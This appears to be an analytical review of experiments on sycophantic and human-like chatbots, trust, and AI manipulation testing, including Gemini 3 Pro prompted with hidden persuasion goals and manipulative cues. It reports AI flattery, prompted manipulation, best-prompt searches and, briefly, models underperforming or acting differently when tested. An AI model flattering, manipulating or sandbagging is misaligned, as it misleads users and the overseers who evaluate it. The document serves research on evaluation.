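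The first vignette study by Cheng and colleagues has a similar pattern, though they give it little attention. Half of the replies were plain and half sounded like a close friend. The trust effects in the table above are for the plain replies. According to the tables in the preprint, the friendly wording reduced the gain in trust in the AI's ability from 0.47 to about 0.09, and the gain in trust in its integrity from 0.61 to about zero. Only the drop for integrity was statistically significant. The friendly wording made no detectable difference to how right people felt, so flattery changed their judgement even when it barely increased their trust in the AI.

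Trust can also fall when users can notice a mistake. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model, and one group's model agreed with them even when they were factually wrong. That group relied on the model 58% of the time, and their reported trust fell during the task.

### Scenario, comparison, dose and outcome

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a third kind of scenario, political opinions, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models, they found that flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more sure of themselves. PsyPost's report *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes their warning about "echo chambers". Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had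 no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

| Study | Scenario | Flattering AI compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | An AI that condemns the user | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair, trust |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot, and no chat | Choices, confidence, demand for the chatbot |
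| Rathje and colleagues | Four political topics | Standard and disagreeing models | Attitudes and certainty |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | An AI that keeps its position | Trust and attitudes |
| Naveed and Fain | Three policy topics, two emails | An ordinary model and an objective one | Approval, opinions, writing quality |

The comparison condition probably explains much of the disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's main objection is that Cheng and colleagues' design could not show how AI advice changes people's judgement relative to no advice. They are right, but this does not show that flattering advice about personal conflicts is harmless. Cheng and colleagues did show that people's sense of being right depends heavily on the AI's verdict, and current models often give the flattering one.

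The amount of flattery also matters. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, adding one sentence to the system prompt cancelled the shift away from people's initial leanings.

The outcome measured may matter more than either side suggests. An appendix table by Conlon and Schwardmann shows that, compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings by a statistically significant 0.12 standard deviations. These people became surer of the way they were already leaning, but their choices did not move apart. Feeling in the right about a quarrel is closer to that kind of confidence than to a choice about money. Both studies may therefore show that strong flattery makes people surer of themselves, while differing on whether it changes what they do.

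The difference in scenarios is the hardest to assess, because no study has used both personal conflicts and tasks with a correct answer. An AI can supply missing facts about taxes or probabilities, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. In a family quarrel, it has only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is involved. But AI may not always help even when a task has a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

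### An experiment that would separate them

A single experiment could vary the scenario, the comparison condition and the degree of flattery while measuring the same outcomes. It could combine the 30 economic tasks with 30 personal dilemmas drawn at random from the Reddit forum, including some in which the forum's users had sided with the writer. Participants would first say which way they were leaning or, for the dilemmas, whether they thought they had been in the wrong. They would then get no advice, or advice from an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or one that argued against their initial view. Afterwards they would make a decision, state their confidence, rate their trust and choose a chatbot for a later task. For the dilemmas, the decision could be a message to the other person, and readers who did not know which condition the participant was in would check it for an apology.

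If the disagreement comes from the choice of scenarios, then compared with no advice, the ordinary chatbot would bring people closer together on the economic tasks and drive them apart on the dilemmas. If it comes from the comparison condition, the ordinary chatbot would bring people closer together on both, and would look harmful only when compared with the disagreeing chatbot. If confidence rose where decisions did not change, the choice of outcome measure would explain part of the disagreement.

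If such an experiment collected 5,000 decisions for each kind of scenario in each condition, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, it would need 40,000 decisions in total, or 4,000 people making ten each. With a τ of 0.2, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between the ordinary chatbot's effects on the two kinds of scenario.

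## Whether human-like personas raise trust

The flattery experiments mainly changed whose side an AI took. Designers can also make a chatbot sound warmer or more human without changing its advice. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendlier style made no detectable difference to how right people felt. But according to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, both the companies that build human-like chatbots and the ethicists who worry about them expect such a style to raise trust.

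Earlier research gives some support to the idea that human-like personas raise trust. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-like features generally made people more willing to use a service AI, although the effect depended heavily on context.

### A human-like chatbot in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more human-like AI. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and about 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul.

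The researchers used these answers and earlier studies to design two sets of changes to the chatbot. The first changed its presentation. The human-like version had a person's name, a human emoji, casual language, and replies that varied in length and speed, while the other version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. The second changed its sociability. The human-like version showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user, while the other version kept mainly to the facts. Combining the two sets gave four chatbots. The study had 2,400 people talk to one chatbot each, with 400 people from each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

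People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least human-like one on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages. But across the six countries, they did not report significantly more trust in it. In the money game, they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations and an interval from about −0.11 to 0.12. For these chatbots and this game, the result rules out an effect as large as the invented one in the headache experiment, which was 0.2 standard deviations.

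The money game may be a poor test of the kind of trust that matters in a chat about food. Participants knew that the AI was playing to maximize its own points, and someone could believe its cooking advice without handing it money. That weakness can't explain the whole result, though, because the trust ratings didn't rise significantly either.

The study also used only one prompt for each combination of features. If the effect on the game varied across ways of making a chatbot human-like, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.15, the interval for the average effect would run from about −0.3 to 0.3. The study is therefore strong evidence about the four versions of GPT-4o it tested, but much weaker evidence about human-like design in general.

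### Brazil and Japan

The overall result may hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised reported trust in Brazil. In Japan, the version with the human name and casual style but without the extra warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on culture and that rules for AI should account for this. They also call the country results exploratory, which describes the results better than that conclusion does.

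Each version had only about 100 participants per country. If the Brazilian rise and the Japanese fall both only just reached significance, they would be about 0.55 standard deviations apart. Even if a version had the same true effect in all six countries, its highest and lowest results would be at least that far apart about 6% of the time, and the researchers compared three human-like versions with the control. Three versions, six outcomes and six countries make 108 country-level estimates, of which about five would look significant if human-like design had no effect anywhere. Because of an upload problem, the researchers had not registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, though they report having followed it.

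In Japan, Egypt and India, participants did not find even the most human-like version significantly more human than the least human-like one. A change in trust in these countries could be a reaction to emojis or slang rather than to human-likeness.

The chatbot also used a local language and name in each country, and an instruction to be casual may produce quite different text in Japanese and in Portuguese. Because the language changed with the country, a cultural difference in how people respond would look the same as a difference in what GPT-4o wrote. Comparing countries that share a language, such as Brazil and Portugal, would hold the wording closer to constant. Such a study would also need to be larger, with about 350 people per version in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects in the two countries.

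### Warmth and competence across four topics

Warmth did raise trust in a smaller experiment. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues analysed data from 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, who talked to Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, setting each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings) in the same way. Each participant talked to the chatbot in all nine combinations for their group and rated each one after two exchanges.

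| Trait | Medium compared with minimal | Maximal compared with minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Warmth | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The figures are increases in trust on a seven-point scale. Competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did. Nearly all the gain from warmth came from making the chatbot moderately warm. Trust in the warmest chatbot was only 0.06 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

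The effect of warmth on trust is hard to interpret because the researchers included trustworthiness in their description of warmth. Their published prompt told the model that warmth is associated with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity". People also rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. In the competence comparison, each extra point of perceived competence came with about 0.78 points of trust. At that rate, the difference in perceived competence would account for roughly half of the effect of warmth.

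Each participant discussed either a factual topic (biology or American history) or a personal one (a healthy lifestyle or relationships). The chatbot seemed more human when people discussed personal topics, but trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds. This is weak evidence that the topic doesn't matter, because only 9 to 20 people in each group discussed each topic. The published figures for human-likeness imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between personal and factual topics. If the error for trust was similar, Kadambi and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more, which is larger than the effect of warmth.

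The test also compared average trust between topics, but generalization depends more on whether warmth adds as much trust in a conversation about biology as in one about a relationship. The abstract says that personal topics "amplified these effects", but higher average ratings for a topic don't show that the effects were larger.

### One prompt for each voice

People may respond differently to a chatbot they use every day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

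One short prompt defined each voice condition. The engaging prompt described a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" personality that expresses feelings and reflects the user's emotions. The neutral prompt specified a "formal, composed, and efficient" personality and a "professional and distant interaction", which is arguably cold rather than neutral. Both conditions used the same two synthetic voices, one resembling a man's and one a woman's, so the choice of speaker alone cannot explain a difference between them. But the prompts changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. Conversations with the engaging voice contained more small talk, and people more often asked the neutral voice for advice.

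Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate tone and personality from content. Their trial can measure the effect of giving ChatGPT's voice mode one of these prompts rather than the other, but not the effect of an expressive voice by itself. Researchers could isolate that effect by having the same words read aloud in a lively and a flat tone.

The comparison between voice and text is even less clear, because the text condition was ordinary ChatGPT without either prompt. It was also the most empathetic of the three conditions, with a language model classifying 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

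The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people in both voice conditions were slightly less dependent on it at the end than those who used text, by 0.07 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. However, the conditions also affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so random assignment doesn't fully protect the adjusted comparison from bias. In a second analysis using every week's ratings, neither difference was significant.

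Fang and colleagues included trust among many additional measures. In their main text, they relate it to dependence rather than to the type of voice, and report that people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it. They measured both at the end, so trust may have led to dependence, dependence may have led to trust, or something else may have led to both.

### Three kinds of humour

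A single trait can seem to have opposite effects depending on which version of it researchers choose. In the first experiment of *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), Dregger, Petz and colleagues had 172 people ask a German-speaking chatbot for film recommendations. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with one of five prompts. Three prompts gave it a style of humour: aggressive (teasing and sarcasm), affiliative (jokes that put people at ease) or self-defeating (jokes at its own expense). The fourth made it serious, and the fifth gave it no personality.

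Satisfaction averaged 2.77 with aggressive humour, 3.51 with affiliative humour and 3.68 with no personality prompt. Aggressive humour made people significantly less satisfied than no prompt. Affiliative humour had no significant effect, but with about 30 people per group, its true effect on satisfaction could be anywhere from a 0.6-point decrease to a 0.3-point increase. The experiment did not measure trust as an outcome.

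Splitting humour into three styles is an improvement, but each style still had only one prompt, and the prompts did not match the styles neatly. Participants rated the self-defeating chatbot 3.47 for affiliative humour and the affiliative chatbot only 3.04. The gap may be due to chance, but it would be risky to treat the affiliative chatbot as the better example of affiliative humour just because of its name.

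Brandt and Wang also got an unexpected result when they tested a companion chatbot with 162 Americans. One version kept a steady style, following a single prompt to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The other analysed each user's recent messages and adjusted its style to match. People rated the steady version as more adaptive, perhaps because the adjustments made the other one seem inconsistent. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had no picture, an animal picture the participant chose, or one the participant designed.

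Neither the style nor the picture had a significant effect on trust. For style, though, the published test implies a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which just missed significance (p = 0.056). That is larger than the effect in the headache experiment, so this null result is weak evidence that style doesn't matter.

### How much the stimuli explain

The trust results look less contradictory when listed with the comparison chatbots. The table includes two experiments from earlier sections.

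| Experiment | Persona | Compared with | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Warm, casual GPT-4o with a human name | Factual GPT-4o with a robot emoji | No significant overall change |
| Yazan and colleagues (Harborview) | Warm GPT-5.4 | Neutral GPT-5.4 | No significant change |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | "Kai", with a human avatar | "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip | No reliable change |
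| Kadambi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 at maximal warmth | Medium warmth | No significant change |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 at maximal warmth | Minimal warmth | 0.60 points higher |

Warmth clearly raised trust only in comparison with a chatbot that researchers had made as cold as they could. Commercial models are usually friendly by default, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that GPT-4o's social skills made their test conservative. Plausibly, coldness lowers trust, while warmth beyond ordinary politeness adds little. This explanation relies on the choice of stimuli, and it has the advantage that both patterns appeared in a single experiment, with the same people and questions.

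The experiments also differed in how many chatbots each person saw. Participants who meet nine versions in a row can compare them, which may exaggerate differences they would hardly notice if they saw only one. Dregger and colleagues gave each person only one version for this reason, as did the other experiments in the table. Comparison between versions could account for some of the 0.60 points, but it doesn't explain why the same participants trusted the medium and maximal versions equally.

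There is less evidence that differences between the participants explain the results. The students in Los Angeles were 21 years old on average, while the six-country study used representative panels, but nobody has tested both groups with the same chatbots. Brazil and Japan may really differ, but chance or differences between GPT-4o's Portuguese and Japanese could also explain the data.

The choice of measure matters more for reliance than for reported trust. *The Decision to Verify* found that warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so a persona might affect reliance even if it doesn't change trust ratings.

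How much the wording of a prompt matters is unknown, because none of these experiments tried several prompts for the same level of a trait. Brandt and Wang came closest with an adaptive chatbot that received new instructions during the conversation, but a single program wrote them all. Testing more prompts need not require more conversations. Kadambi and colleagues already had each person talk to nine chatbots, and with eight they could have compared four differently worded warm prompts with four neutral ones.

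## What safety claims these studies can support

A persona experiment with one prompt per trait can still be useful for safety claims that require evidence from only one well-tested chatbot, but not for claims that require evidence from many models, prompts and topics.

| Claim | Example | Stimuli it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | A chatbot can get people to sign a petition | One chatbot and one petition |
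| This happens on average | Telling models to use facts makes them more persuasive | A sample of the models and topics that the claim covers |
| Model A is riskier than model B | Claude is more persuasive than Grok | Both models, with the same range of prompts and topics |
| This works through mechanism M | Chatbots persuade people by giving them information | Stimuli that vary M but not the rival explanations |
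| This safeguard works | A warning makes AI less persuasive | Many topics and chatbots, including some that try to defeat the safeguard |
| This model is not dangerous | Gemini 3 Pro cannot manipulate people on a dangerous scale | The most effective prompts for every use that could do serious harm |

One case is enough to show that something can happen, as long as neither chance nor a confound explains the result. Four dilemmas were therefore enough for Cheng and colleagues to show that flattering advice can leave people surer of themselves than critical advice does.

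The British persuasion experiments are among the best evidence for a claim about averages, although the advantage of the information prompt depends on the model. The averages also come from people who had already agreed to talk. AISI notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside an experiment.

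A comparison between models can depend on the topics tested. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports how often models attempted persuasion in August 2025. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, did so almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, so a test with only those topics would have found them equally willing. Attempts were less common on clearly harmful topics, where a difference in caution could therefore show up.

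Claims about mechanisms are easy to overstate because many features of a conversation change together. The information prompt made models both more persuasive and less accurate, but AISI warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. Accuracy may have fallen because models that had to produce many facts ran out of reliable ones.

The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut AI persuasion by about half across a range of political questions. This is good evidence that the warning works as a safeguard against the chatbots in their experiments. But a campaign could prompt its chatbot to make light of the warning, so a claim about deliberate misuse would also have to cover that case.

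The claim that a model is not dangerous is the hardest to support because a single counterexample refutes it. If researchers test 20 randomly chosen prompts and find no dangerous effects, up to 14% of such prompts could still be dangerous (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), even if they measured every effect perfectly. With three prompts, the limit is 63%.

### The best prompt and the average prompt

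People who want to misuse a model will look for the prompt that works best, so the average effect may be the wrong figure to report. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, similarly says in a note on automated AI research that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do.

Suppose the possible prompts for a model shift opinions by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. The strongest of 100 random prompts will typically have an effect of about 13 points. That prompt is hard to identify because measured effects also vary by chance. If individual opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each prompt is tested on 100 people, the prompt with the largest measured effect will appear to shift opinions by about 15 points, but its true effect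 will average about 11.5.

That search takes 10,000 people, which would be expensive for most researchers but much less so for someone who can watch how thousands of real users respond. The calculation also implies that safety testers will exaggerate the risk if they try many prompts and report the highest result without testing that prompt again on new people.

Comparing models by their best prompt instead of their average across prompts can change which one looks riskier. Chen and colleagues concluded that Claude models were the most persuasive. Averaged over the two prompts in their second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.9% of participants and GPT-5 moved 15.7%. With each model's more persuasive prompt, the figures were 20.3% and 20.4%, so Claude has no lead for someone choosing both a model and a prompt for a campaign.

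Extra training, as well as prompting, can make a model more persuasive. In the British experiments, training on successful persuasion made a small, publicly downloadable model at least as persuasive as much larger commercial ones. Testing the small model before this training, with any number of prompts, would not have revealed how persuasive it could become.

The average effect, weighted by how often people use each prompt, is the better measure of accidental harm in ordinary use, because a weak effect in millions of everyday conversations can do more total harm than a strong effect that hardly anyone encounters.

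### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

The largest published test of a single model for manipulation comes from the model's developer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health supplements.

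Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around people's reasoning or undermines it, as opposed to persuasion by facts and good arguments. They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone;
- a chat with Gemini 3 Pro in which the system prompt also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt;
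- six information cards that favoured one side, with no AI.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started out neutral or on the side the AI or cards favoured counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

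| Domain and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investing, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Behaviour changed less. With the AI instructed to use cues, 40% of participants were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% after the cards. The figures for investing a bonus in the chosen strategy were 62% and 52%. In every condition, about one person in ten gave up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

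These results firmly support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro can change people's views and choices when someone gives it a hidden goal. They are less clear evidence of manipulation, because the outcome measure also counts people whom the model convinced with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive efficacy".

### Different cards for each domain

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. They base this on odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the AI by the odds with the cards. The odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not. For strengthened beliefs, the odds ratio for the AI instructed to use cues was 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health.

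The percentages suggest that this AI had a larger advantage over the cards at strengthening beliefs in finance than in health because the finance cards worked less well. The AI strengthened beliefs in 49% of cases in finance and 59% in health, while the cards did so in 17% and 58%. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio in finance would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76. For flipped beliefs, the cards account for about half of the gap between finance and health, and the AI's results account for the rest.

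The appendix shows how much the cards differed. The health cards read like comments from enthusiastic or disappointed customers ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), and participants believed they came from focus groups. The finance cards summarized analysts' views, and the policy cards supposedly summarized search results. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the persuasive health cards may explain the weak result in health. They also suggest that safety training made the model stiff on health topics, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Both explanations may be true, but the odds ratios cannot distinguish between their effects.

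The domains also contained very few scenarios. Everyone in the finance experiments chose between a safe and a risky fund, with one pair of funds for Britain and the United States and another for India. The finance result therefore comes from two versions of a single decision and may not apply to loans, pensions or insurance. The health experiments had three pairs of supplements, and participants picked the health problem that interested them.

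A fairer comparison of domains would use the same kind of card in all three and include a group that saw neither cards nor AI. It would also test several decisions per domain, to show whether the difference between finance and health is larger than the differences among financial decisions.

### Countries and their policies

There were three policies for each country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the status of gig workers. Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or live facial recognition by the police. British participants considered tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail or facial recognition. Local topics make the task realistic, but a difference in results between India and the other two countries could be due to the people or the policies.

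The results for Britain and the United States suggest that the choice of policies affected the results. In finance and health, where both countries had the same funds and supplements, neither belief outcome differed significantly between the countries. Both outcomes differed in public policy, where two of the three topics were different. The cards on facial recognition were almost identical, so comparing the countries on that policy alone would remove most of the confound.

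Topics can't explain all the differences between countries, though. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, including all eight in health, where the supplements were the same in all three countries. People in India were more willing to consult a health adviser and to give up part of their bonus for a supplement, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

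But the tests between countries combine the experimental conditions, so they don't measure how well the AI worked in each country. Suppose 60% of people in India and 30% in Britain would sign a petition after either the cards or the AI. The AI would have no advantage in either country, yet the difference between countries would be highly significant. To show that manipulation varies by country, researchers have to compare the AI's advantage over the cards in each one. Akbulut and colleagues are right to advise testing wherever a company will offer a model, but their evidence for it is weaker than the number of significant results suggests.

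### More manipulative cues without clearly more success

In the policy experiments, another language model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the system prompt asked Gemini to use them and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between these two conditions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more frequent cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that testers need to measure both frequency and success.

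This is reasonable advice, but the experiments do not show that the cues are useless. When the prompt asked for cues, beliefs flipped for about 3 percentage points more people (95% interval from roughly 3 points fewer to 9 points more). In finance and health, three of the eight outcomes were significantly more common with that prompt, although nobody counted the cues there.

The experiments also cannot show which cues work. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed, while attacks on other groups and attempts to raise doubt about other sources of information were more common in those that succeeded. Guilt may put people off, or Gemini may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning individual cues.

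Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users, which let them prompt Gemini more aggressively than would have been acceptable with human participants. With the prompt that asked for cues, 64.5% of replies contained at least one, about twice the rate with real people, although the simulated users also behaved differently. Ethics therefore limits what human studies can test, and anyone using them to argue that a model is safe has to account for prompts that no ethics committee would approve.

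The only result that resembles ordinary use also came from simulated users. When Gemini only had to help someone decide, 1.9% of its replies were flagged. If one conversation in a thousand had a manipulative prompt and the rest were ordinary, about 97% of flagged replies would come from ordinary conversations at these rates. Many could be false alarms, because the published accuracy figures imply that the checking model wrongly flagged about 5% of clear examples without a cue. Still, a test that used only malicious prompts would leave most of the flagged replies unexamined.

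### Manipulation tests in safety reports

Companies have started to use such tests when they release models. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September of that year. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The 2026 version still calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

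Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the human study behind that model's release, which had 610 participants in Britain. Some saw cards, and the others talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its later, larger evaluation as part of the foundation for such tests.

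| Source | Models | People | Prompts | Topics | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, release report | 2 | 610 | One adversarial condition | Number not stated | Threshold not reached |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 1 | 10,101 | Two kinds | 8 policies, one choice of funds, 3 pairs of supplements | Results depend on domain and country |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 19,145 | Two | 2 issues | Claude most persuasive, Grok least |
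| AISI | 19 | Over 76,000 | Eight strategies | 707 issues | Information matters more than personalization |

The release report has the smallest study, but its conclusion needs the most evidence. Even with 421 people per model, the number Google gives for the adversarial condition, only about half would count towards each belief measure. The study could then reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more between the two models, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the new model is no more manipulative than the old one.

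Google also bases its conclusion on the threshold's requirement of severe harm and on results that, it says, were not even near the level at which it would investigate further. The manipulation section gives no figure for that level, so outsiders cannot judge whether the margin was large enough to allow for a better prompt or a more sensitive topic. That margin matters because, under the 2026 framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for release.

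xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that mention manipulation or related ideas, but say that methods for measuring manipulation are still limited and standards are only beginning to form.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They say the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm, so they measure minor outcomes instead, such as donations from a bonus. A regulator could use such a study to show that a system changes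 people's choices, but would need other evidence that the changes are likely to do significant harm.

A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem and on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same concern would apply to studies of manipulation if a model could tell a paid participant from a real user.

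### When a narrow test is worth acting on

If researchers must sample prompts and topics broadly before drawing any conclusion, their results may come too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. Google published its release report in November 2025 and the study of 10,101 people in March 2026. By October 2026 it was publishing safety results for a newer model. Chen and colleagues ran a second study to catch up because a new generation of models appeared soon after they began their first.

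A narrow result can also justify a precaution without establishing a general claim. Suppose delaying a release costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%. A study with one prompt and three topics could easily raise someone's estimate above 2%, even if they still think the model is far more likely to be safe.

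A study that finds an alarming effect with one prompt shows that the danger exists for at least that prompt, but if it finds no effect, other prompts could still be dangerous. A company that relies on small studies should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to investigate and a good result as only slightly reassuring.

Google already tests its models' cybersecurity abilities in stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which triggered an alert. Google then looked at 13 harder and more realistic challenges. The model could not complete any of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. A manipulation test could work the same way, starting with a few hundred people and the strongest known prompts, then adding more topics and countries if the results are worrying.

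Researchers can cover some of the range of prompts without participants. For Gemini 3 Pro, for example, outside testers used about 75,000 prompts to look for harmful replies on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Such a test can't show whether the replies would change anyone's mind, but it can help researchers choose which prompts to try on people.

Researchers who have no time for a broader study can still limit their claims to what they tested, which requires no extra participants and almost no extra time. Google could write that Gemini 3 Pro was not detectably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro among 610 British participants, with one kind of adversarial prompt. Akbulut and colleagues could say that Gemini 3 Pro led more people to change their choice between two invented funds than six cards of analysts' opinions did, instead of calling AI manipulation highly effective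 in finance.

Regulators and executives may find such sentences less useful, because they still have to decide about prompts and topics that nobody tested. But they can see from the careful wording which part of that decision rests on data and which part on their own judgement. A company can also add its reasons for expecting the result to hold more widely.
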